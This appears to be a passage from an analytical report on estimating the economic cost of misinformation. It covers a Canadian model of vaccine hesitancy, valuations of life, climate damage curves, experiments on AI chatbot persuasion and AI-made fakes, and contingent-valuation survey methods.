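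The panel first adjusted the model until it reproduced what had happened in Canada, including about 7,900 deaths. It then ran three imaginary versions of 2021. In "No Hoax", everyone who had believed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated accepted the vaccine as soon as they could get it. In "No Cover-Up", everyone who had believed that vaccines cause many problems that are covered up did so. In "Full Vaccine Acceptance", the whole population aged 12 and over did. The differences from the real year were:

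| Scenario | More people vaccinated | Fewer hospital admissions | Fewer deaths | Hospital costs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Hoax | 2.35 million | 13,000 | 2,800 | C$299 million |
| No Cover-Up | 3.23 million | 16,000 | 2,900 | C$372 million |
| Full Vaccine Acceptance | 4.33 million | 18,000 | 3,000 | C$387 million |

According to the Council's headline figures, which come from the first row, misinformation contributed to vaccine hesitancy in more than 2.3 million people, about 2,800 deaths and C$300 million in hospital costs. Much of the harm came from delayed vaccination. In the No Hoax scenario, older people who in reality put off vaccination got their doses before the autumn wave, which prevented more deaths than the extra vaccinations in later months.

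### Did the beliefs cause the refusals?

The figure of 2.3 million depends little on the simulation and is roughly a count of vaccine-hesitant Canadians who thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. An Abacus Data poll in August 2021 found that 7% of Canadian adults were reluctant to get vaccinated and another 7% refused, or about 2.1 million people in each group. In that poll, 34% of the reluctant and 73% of the refusers agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. Those shares come to 2.25 million people, close to the model's result.

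Treating that count as the effect of misinformation also assumes that misinformation gave these people the belief and that they would have got vaccinated without the belief. The Council of Canadian Academies cites evidence from surveys and experiments that misinformation has some effect on hesitancy. But in the model, the panel set the effect at its maximum by assuming that everyone who held the belief would accept the vaccine once they stopped believing it.

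Someone who distrusts the government or dislikes vaccines in general may also decide to refuse first, then adopt the claim that the pandemic is exaggerated to justify that decision. The poll is as consistent with this explanation as with the Council's. Refusers trusted doctors less than others did, and reluctant people were likely to report low trust in government, a preference for avoiding vaccines and doubts about how quickly companies had developed the pandemic vaccines.

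Among refusers, 73% thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated and 85% thought vaccine harms were covered up, so at least 58% believed both. In the No Hoax scenario, these people lose the first belief but keep the second. Someone who still thinks the authorities are hiding the vaccine's dangers seems unlikely to get it on the first available day.

When the panel varied infection rates, vaccination rates and hospital costs by 10%, its results stayed within roughly 10% of the average. It did not vary the share of believers who would have accepted the vaccine, which is much less certain. If half of them would have accepted it, the estimate of extra vaccinations falls from 2.35 million to about 1.2 million.

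Other choices lower the estimate. The model gives unvaccinated people the same weekly risk of infection in every scenario, although more vaccination would probably have reduced the spread of the virus. Official counts missed some cases and deaths, and the costs leave out doctors' fees, lost wages and long COVID. The Council calls its results conservative because of omissions like these, and its public summary puts the cost at "at least $300 million". That wording is justified only if the link from belief to vaccine refusal is as strong as the panel assumed, because a much weaker link could put the true hospital cost below C$300 million.

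### What the deaths are worth

The C$300 million covers only hospital treatment, so it puts no value on the 2,800 deaths themselves. Canadian regulators would have to count the deaths, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy on Cost-Benefit Analysis* requires federal departments to use an official value of a statistical life when they put a price on changes in the risk of death.

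In a 2009 review for the Canadian government, Lauraine Chestnut and Paul De Civita recommended valuing each death at C$6.5 million in 2007 dollars, a figure Health Canada has used for deaths from air pollution. That is about C$8.3 million in 2021 dollars. At that value, the 2,800 deaths represent a loss of about C$23 billion, nearly 80 times the hospital costs. Chestnut and De Civita also suggested testing results with lower and upper values of C$3.5 million and C$9.5 million, which give losses of C$12 billion and C$34 billion after the same inflation adjustment.

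Some analysts prefer to value years of life, because someone who dies at 80 loses fewer years than someone who dies at 30. *Value of statistical life* (2026), from Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, recommends A$5.9 million for a statistical life and A$253,000 for a year of life, in 2025 dollars. At these values, the Canadian deaths would come to about A$17 billion if counted as lives, but only A$11 billion if counted as the 45,000 years of life lost.

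A death rate borrowed from the Canadian model allows a dollar estimate for Facebook too. In the No Hoax scenario, about 1.2 fewer people die for every 1,000 extra people vaccinated. If the same ratio held for the 3 million Americans, about 3,600 of them died as a result. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million in 2021, which makes the loss about $42 billion. The same calculation gives under $1 billion for the flagged falsehoods alone. These figures are only illustrative, since the two countries had different epidemics and vaccination campaigns, and the Canadian ratio assumes that people got their doses early. Still, the result depends more on which stories the analyst counts as harmful than on the value assigned to a life. Replacing the American value with the lowest Canadian one would cut the total by roughly two thirds, while counting only flagged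 content cuts it by 98%.

These sums also exclude any epistemic or civic harm itself. They are the monetary value of deaths that followed from a change in belief, so they would be the same whether the public's trust in doctors later collapsed or recovered.

### Totals with no counterfactual

A counterfactual is an account of what would have happened without the thing under study. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada’s Cost-Benefit Analysis Guide for Regulatory Proposals* calls this the baseline. It tells departments to forecast what is likely to happen if the government does nothing, and to credit a regulation only with the difference it makes. It also calls for strong empirical evidence of a link before anyone quantifies effects that the regulation does not directly aim at.

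The best-known total for the cost of false news would not meet that standard. In 2019 CHEQ, a cybersecurity company, and Roberto Cavazos, an economist at the University of Baltimore, put the cost to the world economy at $78 billion a year. Half of that, $39 billion, was for stock market losses. But a temporary fall in share prices is not an equal loss to society. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered within minutes. People who sold during the fall lost money, but the people who bought from them gained it. An estimate of the social cost would have to measure lasting effects, such as an investment that a company abandoned.

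CHEQ and Cavazos also included what companies spend on managing their reputations. Some of that spending is a real cost of falsehood, just as a household's air filter is a cost of pollution, but companies would pay for public relations even if nobody lied about them. Adding up every cost connected with false news therefore gives a total larger than any policy could save.

Local figures can mislead in the same way. In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 rules, some influenced by vaccine misinformation, occupied the centre of Ottawa for several weeks. The Council of Canadian Academies reports that this cost the city C$36 million and that one closed shopping centre lost an estimated C$23 million in sales a day. But many shoppers presumably bought the same things elsewhere or later, and some protesters would have come without any misinformation. The Council did not add these sums to its model's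 results. The model's counterfactual is implausible, but a critic who thinks that only a third of believers would have accepted the vaccine can rerun the model with that assumption, a kind of correction that the $78 billion figure doesn't allow.

### What climate economists have learned

Climate economists have used damage functions since the early 1990s to turn a rise in global temperature into a percentage of world output lost. Their estimates still differ by large factors, even though they have far more data than anyone has on misinformation.

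Part of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for this work, let damage grow roughly with the square of the temperature rise. In 2012 Martin Weitzman proposed adding a second term to a curve of that kind:

D = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754],

where T is warming in degrees Celsius and D is the share of output lost. The term with the power of 6.754 is Weitzman's addition.

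| Warming | Loss without the added term | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

We could not distinguish the two curves at 2°C with any realistic set of data, and we have no data at 6°C. Weitzman chose the extra term to allow for catastrophe rather than to fit observations. An analyst who fits a curve to today's fake recordings and extends it to a world with a hundred times as many will also have to decide, without data from that world, whether to allow for catastrophe.

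Each extra vaccination can also prevent fewer deaths as acceptance rises. In the Canadian model, the first 2.35 million extra vaccinations prevent 2,800 deaths, but the nearly 2 million more needed to reach full acceptance prevent only about 200 further deaths. Multiplying the number of refusals by a fixed number of deaths per refusal would badly overstate the gain from persuading the last group.

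Smooth damage curves also miss thresholds. Climate scientists worry that ice sheets could begin to collapse irreversibly at a temperature nobody can specify in advance. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model of the news market also has a threshold, where falsehood becomes cheap enough to be worth producing.

Economists also disagree about whether heat lowers output once or slows its growth every year. A single loss of 1% is still about 1% after 50 years, whereas cutting growth by one percentage point every year leaves output about 40% lower. Researchers who study trust would need to know whether a wave of fabricated recordings lowers trust for a while or makes it fall a little further every year. They could not tell which from a survey taken just after the wave.

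Even a well-resourced estimate can depend on a few bad numbers. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate that past emissions had already committed the world to an income 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without climate change, a loss of about $38 trillion a year. A network of central banks used the work in its scenarios for testing the financial system.

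In August 2025 other economists showed that faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s had distorted the results. When they left Uzbekistan out, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions, the estimate furthest from the data, fell from 62% to 23%. A separate critique showed that the paper had understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. After correcting for both problems, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz put the mid-century loss at 17%, close to their original central estimate, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

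The critics found the problem by removing one country at a time. A comparable check on the Canadian figures would be to replace the poll they depend on. The Council of Canadian Academies mentions an Angus Reid poll in which 90% of unvaccinated people thought the health risks of COVID-19 were overstated. Using that share instead of Abacus Data's would push the estimate well above 2.3 million people. Neither poll asked people whether they would have got vaccinated if they had believed something else.

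## What is known about AI's effect at each step

Applying the damage formula to AI requires evidence about AI-made falsehoods and chatbot conversations. Since 2025, researchers have learned a lot about some of the formula's steps and almost nothing about others.

In the table, "measured" means several large studies have estimated the quantity directly. "Partly measured" means the figures cover a stand-in for the quantity or only part of it, and "unknown" means no credible figure exists.

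| Step | Grade | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of false content made with AI | Partly measured | AI's share of what fact-checkers examine |
| Number of people who see it | Partly measured | Views of some posts, and what people remember seeing |
| Change in opinion after talking to a chatbot | Measured | Paid participants discussing politics by text |
| Change in how accurate people's beliefs are | Partly measured | Accuracy of chatbots' claims, and a few tests of knowledge |
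| Change in behaviour | Partly measured | Petitions and small donations |
| Effect on elections and trust in institutions | Unknown | News reports and people's accounts of their own trust |
| Effect of a small loss of trust or democracy on income | Unknown | Comparisons between countries that differ greatly |

### How much there is and who sees it

Based on what it saw in 2024, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact wrongly predicted that AI would play a relatively small part in misinformation in 2025. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes a "step change in volume", and its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. The worldwide share may be higher. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 2,189 claims that fact-checkers examined between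 January 1 and April 21, 2026, 31% of which involved AI-generated or AI-altered content.

Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so these shares partly reflect their interests. A bizarre video attracts their attention more easily than a misleading sentence, and a fake that nobody suspects never reaches them. Better detection may not solve this soon. The British government says there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026).

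A rising share also doesn't prove that people see more falsehoods in total. Someone who used to paste a false caption on an old photograph may now generate a new picture instead. If AI only replaced older methods, its share would grow even if the harm did not.

Some fakes are more harmful than others. Full Fact and the University of Westminster classified 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026 and together drew tens of millions of views. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* reports that 94 of the items (84%) gave a substantively false or misleading impression, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers judged that 46 items (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific consequence, such as a riot, a financial scam, damage to someone's health or less willingness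 to deal with the police. They judged that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

An analyst who assigned a standard loss to every AI fake would therefore count losses for the majority that probably led to nothing beyond a mistaken impression. That impression should count as a loss in itself only if the analyst is valuing epistemic harm rather than just its consequences.

The classification also gives a rough idea of how much of the potential harm is diffuse. The researchers found 39 possible outcomes that could affect much or all of society, such as a shift in attitudes to climate policy, and only 19 that would affect a single person, a particular community or scattered individuals such as scam victims. These are judgements about what could happen, and the 112 items are not a random sample, so the proportions cannot be applied to all AI fakes.

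Views are easier to count than consequences, but a count can mislead unless it is compared with total views. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) mentions a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden that had more than 17 million views on social media. Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views, which was 0.04% of all views on the platform in that quarter.

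Exposure is also very uneven. Budak and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 American election. Another study found that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Many of the people who see the most already hold extreme views, so one more false post may change their minds very little. Multiplying total views by the average effect on an ordinary person would then overstate the change in belief. But Budak and colleagues think this small group poses the greatest risk of real-world harm, since one violent person can do a great deal of damage.

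AI fakes may not follow the same pattern. Most of the older studies identified falsehood by the website it came from, but a generated picture can spread between ordinary accounts without involving any website. Asking people what they have seen doesn't help much, because people who can't recognise fakes can't count them. Before Britain's local and devolved elections in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that millions of people said they were seeing AI-generated political content, according to Cooke (2026). But in a YouGov poll for Full Fact that March, only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine.

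Many people also get information directly from AI. Şimşek reports that by December 2025, 24% of the public used AI search tools every week, about twice the share a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 24, it was 40%. Kotran cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information. AI answers may have a larger effect than deepfakes, whether good or bad, because people ask for them and tend to read them.

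### What a conversation does to opinions

Researchers know most about what happens when someone discusses politics with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about nine minutes with a model that the researchers had told which position to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

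The average conversation with AI raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group, while reading a 200-word message written by AI raised it by about 7 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

In the same month, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues about real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100. That is much less than in the British experiments but more than the usual effect of political advertising, which the paper puts at under one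 percentage point of the vote. *Scientific American* reports larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and the largest among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had firm views about Trump and far fewer had thought about psychedelics, which probably explains much of the difference. An analyst therefore can't take a figure from one topic and apply it to another.

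*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive conversations nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But in the British experiments, which were much larger, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another.

Newer models are even more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders. AI shifted opinions by about 14 points, while debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted them by 8.3. The difference seems to come from the amount of information AI gave, about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited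 it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

For valuation, how long an effect lasts matters as much as its initial size. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The comparison with debaters included a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among participants in the follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of debaters and other human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

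Drawing straight lines between these results gives a rough estimate of the total effect over time. If 39% of the initial effect remains after one month and 15% after ten, the average over the ten months is about 31%, or 4 points, compared with 12.9 at the start. An analyst who assumed the initial shift lasted all ten months would overstate the total by a factor of about three. Repeated conversations could offset the decay, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research.

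These numbers don't measure epistemic harm, because someone who moves ten points towards a policy after hearing good evidence for it is better informed. But some of the evidence was bad. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. In the election experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts.

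False claims don't seem to persuade people more than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. People could not filter out the errors, so the damage to their knowledge would depend on how many errors the model made. To estimate that damage, researchers would have to test what participants knew before and after, as well as ask their opinion of a policy.

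### From opinions to actions

The damage formula multiplies the change in belief by the share of changed beliefs that lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, give a reason to doubt that this works for AI. They used AI models to ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

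The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the techniques. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did.

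If that holds elsewhere, multiplying a change in opinion by a fixed conversion rate will miss harm among people whose opinions didn't change. A chatbot could get someone who already distrusts vaccines to skip an appointment without making them any more distrustful. Analysts would do better to measure actions directly than to estimate them from opinions.

The evidence for a complete separation is weaker than it appears. The researchers compared 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. Comparing versions of the AI also doesn't show that individuals act independently of their beliefs.

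Giving to charity is a slightly bigger commitment than signing a petition, which takes a minute and costs nothing. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, against 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither effect was detectable when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later. Nobody has comparable results for decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing a vaccine. The participants were also paid for their attention, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing about politics with an AI that is trying to persuade them.

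### Elections and the slow loss of trust

The 2026 American midterms were a test of whether AI fakes would obviously damage an election. Campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to a *New York Times* report that Kotran cites. But by late October, Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case of a deepfake misleading voters.

The lack of an example counts against the prediction that fakes would regularly deceive large groups of voters in ways everyone could see. Journalists and rival campaigns had every reason to find such a case, so an analyst should lower the estimated chance of such a shock.

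The finding tells us less about quieter effects. It covers only the period before election day, and a fake may do most damage when there is no time left to correct it. Three days before Ireland's presidential vote, a deepfake falsely claimed that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, although she still won (Newswav, *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*). Some uses of technology also come to light late. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to be neglecting data, and the public learned only afterwards that it had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier on Security, 2025), which gives this example, warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not be known until 2027 or later.

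A search for standout deepfakes would also miss the disputed recording of Michigan candidate Jeremy Moss, which did epistemic harm even though nobody has shown it was made with AI.

Slow losses of trust are hard to detect. Suppose that AI fakes lower the share of people who trust elections by one percentage point a year, starting with a fall from 50% to 49%. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people can differ by more than four points by chance. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point fall, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each poll. After ten years the loss would be ten points and easy to see, but many other things would have changed too, so nobody could tell how much of the loss AI had caused.

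Political scientists who worry about this effect are therefore mostly making predictions. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told The Express Tribune that misleading political content risks further eroding Americans' trust in institutions. Surveys in which people report on their own trust don't establish whether such predictions are right, partly because people are poor judges of why their attitudes have shifted. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), 48% of the British public say that political misinformation has affected their trust in institutions such as the government and parliament. Newswav reports the same poll differently, as 48% of the 80% who are concerned about misinformation, which would be about 38% of the public. Either way, the question covers all misinformation, not just AI-generated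 misinformation, and doesn't measure how much trust has changed.

An experiment can isolate the cause. One did so by showing readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* how hard AI images are to spot, but it measured the effect of one reminder rather than years of exposure.

### From trust and democracy to national income

Economists have estimated how much richer democracy and trust make a country, and their results might be used to complete the chain from AI's effects to a money value. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson compared 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. They adjusted for countries often becoming democratic during an economic crisis, which would otherwise distort the comparison. They estimated that 25 years after a country became democratic, its income per person was about 20% higher than it would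 otherwise have been.

Suppose that losing democracy simply reversed this gain. Income would end up a sixth lower, which for an American economy of about $30 trillion is a loss of $5 trillion a year. The expected cost of AI would then depend on how much it raises the chance of losing democracy:

| Increase in the chance of losing democracy | Expected yearly loss, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $0.5 billion |
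| 0.1 percentage points | $5 billion |
| 1 percentage point | $50 billion |

No evidence favours one of these rows over the others. The result varies a hundredfold because the analyst has to guess one number, and the precision of the economic research does not narrow that range.

The 20% estimate also comes mainly from countries that gained democracy, many of them poor, and a rich country that lost it might suffer more or less. Acemoglu and his co-authors classify each country in each year as either a democracy or not, so their estimate can't be used for a country that stays democratic while its elections become less informed. That is the case most people who worry about AI fakes have in mind. Taking 1% of the effect for a democracy that is "1% worse" would require a scale of democratic quality, which their study doesn't contain.

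Trust seems more promising, because surveys measure how much of it there is. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997). Yearly growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher where the share of people who said most people can be trusted was 10 points higher. If this estimate is taken literally, a one-point fall in trust would slow growth by 0.08 points a year. After 25 years, income would be about 2% lower, or $600 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion.

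That is a very large sum for a change too small for an ordinary poll to detect, and there are good reasons not to believe it. Reliable courts and honest officials may make people both richer and more trusting, in which case a fall in trust alone would cost much less. Differences in trust between countries such as Norway and Brazil have built up over generations and may have little in common with what happens when people in one country see a lot of fake videos. The survey question is also about other people in general, and someone can stop believing recordings of politicians but still trust their neighbours.

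Multiplying such an estimate by a small AI-caused change gives an unreliable result because all the uncertainty about the change carries through. If AI's effect on trust could be anywhere from a two-point fall to a one-point rise, the result could be anywhere from a loss of $1.2 trillion a year to a gain of $600 billion. An analyst could use these figures to show what a given loss of trust would cost, but not to estimate what AI costs.

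### The case that AI improves public knowledge

AI could plausibly increase trust or knowledge. Kotran argues that it could counteract the polarising effects of social media. Social media feeds promote whatever holds people's attention, whereas a chatbot answers the question someone asks. AI companies also earn money from lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, so they have a commercial reason to make models reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story instead of scrolling a feed may therefore get better information, with less of it from the political fringe.

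Some experimental evidence supports this. Luettgau and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves. Other researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, with effects that lasted at least two months. But a later experiment by some of the same researchers found that AI could also talk people into them.

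Everyday chatbots also make mistakes on the questions where people most need help. When Full Fact (2026) asked several of them about fake images and false claims then circulating online, multiple models repeated the misinformation, some even after Full Fact had published a correction. Full Fact chose difficult cases, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions, but they show that people can't rely on a chatbot to check whether a picture is real.

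Whether AI helps or harms on balance depends on what people would have done without it. Someone who would otherwise have searched the internet carefully learns nothing extra from using a chatbot, but someone who would have believed the first post in their feed may learn a lot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of what people learn from chatbots is true, compared with 75% from social media and 97% from newspapers. Each hour that moves to a chatbot from social media raises the accuracy of what people learn in that hour by 15 percentage points, and each hour that moves from newspapers lowers it by 7. Even though the chatbot's accuracy stays the same, the net effect is positive if more than about a third of the hours come from social media and negative if fewer do.

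Surveys show how many people use chatbots but not which sources they use less as a result. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about persuasion. Much political advocacy by people is selective or misleading, so AI that makes some false claims could still be better than what it replaces. They say researchers need to know how often AI displaces other influences, or reaches people who would have met none, before they can turn effects per conversation into a net effect on society.

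The baseline may also change over time if chatbots draw readers from newspapers, as in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model. A study comparing chatbot users with newspaper readers in 2026 would measure the immediate difference but not any later loss of reporting.

Many decisions don't require knowing whether AI as a whole is good or bad for public knowledge. A government deciding whether to make AI companies label synthetic images only needs to know what difference the labels would make. The rule could be worth its cost even if AI greatly improves public knowledge overall, or a waste of money even if AI does serious damage that labels don't prevent. Researchers can test the effect of labels in a randomised experiment, but they can't test the overall effect of AI that way.

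## How stated-preference surveys work and where they go wrong

Even if experiments established exactly how many people a label on synthetic images saves from a false belief, a government would still need to know what that is worth to them. Economists can sometimes infer this from behaviour, but behaviour reveals very little about non-use value, the value people place on things they don't use themselves. Someone who cares about the coast of Alaska but never goes there buys no plane ticket and pays no extra for a house with a view of it. Donations to protect the coast don't show its full value either, because some people who care as much as the donors leave the giving to them. Likewise, nothing a College Park resident buys will show how much they want their neighbours to be able to trust a recording of the mayor. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues,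 2017) therefore describes surveys as the only available way to estimate non-use value.

### A contingent valuation, step by step

Suppose College Park is considering a small office that would investigate suspicious pictures and recordings of local officials. A contingent valuation starts with a scenario that describes the current situation, the proposed change and what would bring it about. In this invented example, residents wait 15 days on average for a reliable verdict on a suspected fake, and the office would cut the wait to one day. Johnston and colleagues warn against undefined terms such as "high" and "low", which respondents interpret differently. They recommend at least four to six focus groups to test whether people understand and believe the scenario, and more for goods that are unfamiliar or hard to quantify.

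The scenario also needs a believable means of payment that people cannot avoid. If payment is by donation, residents can support the office and let others pay for it. Renters don't pay property tax directly, and shoppers can lower their sales tax by buying less. Economists agree that the means of payment can change the result, but they don't agree on which is best.

The interviewer then asks whether the respondent would vote for the office if it added, say, $50 a year to the household's taxes. Researchers pick the sum at random from a small set, so each answer reveals only whether the household's willingness to pay is above or below it. The answers together might look like this:

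| Extra tax per year | $10 | $50 | $100 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 69% | 50% | 27% | 5% |

These shares fit the formula

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bt)),

where t is the tax, a is 1 and b is 0.02. Mean willingness to pay is a/b, or $50, if some households can have negative values. If the analyst counts every negative value as zero, the mean is ln(1 + e^a)/b, or about $66. A more cautious method fits no curve and assumes that a household which would pay $50 but not $100 would pay exactly $50:

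(10 × 0.69) + (40 × 0.50) + (50 × 0.27) + (100 × 0.05) ≈ $45.

The same answers therefore give three different means. An analyst valuing the prevention of an oil spill can safely rule out negative values, since almost nobody would pay to have a spill. But some residents of College Park might see the office as a censor and pay to be rid of it. The fitted curve implies that 27% of households would vote against the office even if it were free, and setting their values to zero leaves out the cost to them.

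The last step is to multiply the mean by the number of households. If College Park has 6,000, a mean of $50 gives $300,000 a year. This total assumes that people who didn't answer the survey value the office as much as those who did. If only 40% answered and the rest would pay nothing, the total is $120,000. The analyst must also decide whose values to count, because people in neighbouring Atlanta may care about College Park's politics too. Johnston and colleagues say the affected population is especially hard to identify for non-use value, and recommend reporting totals under several assumptions about non-respondents.

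### How a choice experiment produces a price

A choice experiment breaks a policy into features and varies them. In *Ex-ante and ex-post measures to mitigate hypothetical bias*, Colombo, Budziński and colleagues (2020) surveyed 800 people about organic olive growing in Andalusia, southern Spain. Each choice card showed two possible futures and the current situation. The futures differed in their effects on climate change, biodiversity, water pollution, soil erosion and farm jobs, and would add between €2 and €51 a year to the respondent's taxes.

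To analyse such choices, economists usually assume that a person's satisfaction with an option is

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_c c + ε,

where each x is a feature, c is the cost, each β is the weight people give to it, and ε stands for influences that the researcher cannot see. Let V be U without ε. In the standard model, the probability that someone picks option i is e^(V_i) divided by the sum of e^V over all the options on the card. Software finds the weights that best predict people's choices. Willingness to pay for one more unit of the first feature is then

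−β₁ / β_c.

This ratio converts satisfaction into money. If cutting the wait for a verdict by one day adds 0.06 to satisfaction and each dollar of tax subtracts 0.02, residents would pay $3 for each day cut.

Dividing by the cost weight can make the result unstable. If that weight were −0.005 instead of −0.02, the same day would be worth $12. People who care strongly about an issue may hardly look at the cost, which pushes its weight towards zero. A survey about free elections could then produce a very large value mainly because respondents ignored the price.

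Choice experiments suit a government that wants to know which parts of a policy people value. Contingent valuation works better for a change that people think of as a whole, as some do with a landscape and may do with democracy. Johnston and colleagues recommend neither method as the default. They prefer a single yes-or-no question where possible, because people who answer a dozen questions can start to answer strategically, get tired or take shortcuts.

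### From Alaska to the Gulf of Mexico

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Later that year a US appeals court ruled that damages for harm to nature could include existence value, so the money at stake in the lawsuits depended partly on surveys. The state of Alaska hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson. In early 1991 the team's interviewers visited 1,043 people across the country, described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years, and asked whether the household would pay a one-time tax for it.

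The median household would pay $31, which came to $2.8 billion across about 91 million households. When the team published the study in a journal in 2003, it instead used a cautious mean of about $54, which raised the total to $4.9 billion. The median is the highest tax that would win a majority vote, but cost-benefit analysis requires the mean, which gives more weight to the minority who would pay a great deal. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million in 1991, before any court had judged the survey.

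Consultants for Exxon assembled evidence that surveys could not reliably measure non-use value. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the lead federal agency in the damage assessment, responded by appointing an expert panel under two Nobel prize-winning economists, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel concluded that contingent valuation could produce estimates reliable enough for use in court, if researchers met a demanding list of conditions. Johnston and colleagues revised that advice after two more decades of research:

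| Design choice | NOAA panel (1993) | Johnston and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Way of asking | In person | Depends on the study, with caution about telephones |
| Form of question | Vote in a referendum | A referendum where that is realistic |
| Measure | Willingness to pay | Depends on the decision, though willingness to pay is often easier to estimate |
| "No answer" option | Include it | Not always necessary |
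| Sensitivity to the amount of the good | A survey that lacks it is unreliable | One of several tests to weigh together |

The largest study of this kind followed the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010, when a well operated by BP leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Richard Bishop and 19 colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017 that American households would pay $153 each, or $17.2 billion in total, to prevent similar damage. By then, BP had agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for the harm to natural resources.

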